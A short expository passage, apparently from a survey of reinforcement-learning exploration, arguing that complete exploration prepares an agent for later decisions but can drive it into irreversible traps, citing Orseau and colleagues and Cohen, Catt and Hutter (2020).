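The criterion is easier to defend when the later task is unknown. If a decision earns a reward between 0 and 1, basing it on a fake history with an error of 0.05 instead of the real one lowers the best expected reward by at most 0.05. A robot that has explored completely is therefore prepared for almost any decision that depends on what it could have observed.

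Even then, a designer may not want complete exploration. Suppose the worlds differ in what lies at the bottom of a shaft, and the robot can find out only by falling in and being destroyed. If the rest of the building takes a limited time to learn, a policy that explores completely would learn it first and then send the robot into the shaft. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids inescapable traps, but other guarantees of thorough learning carry this danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.
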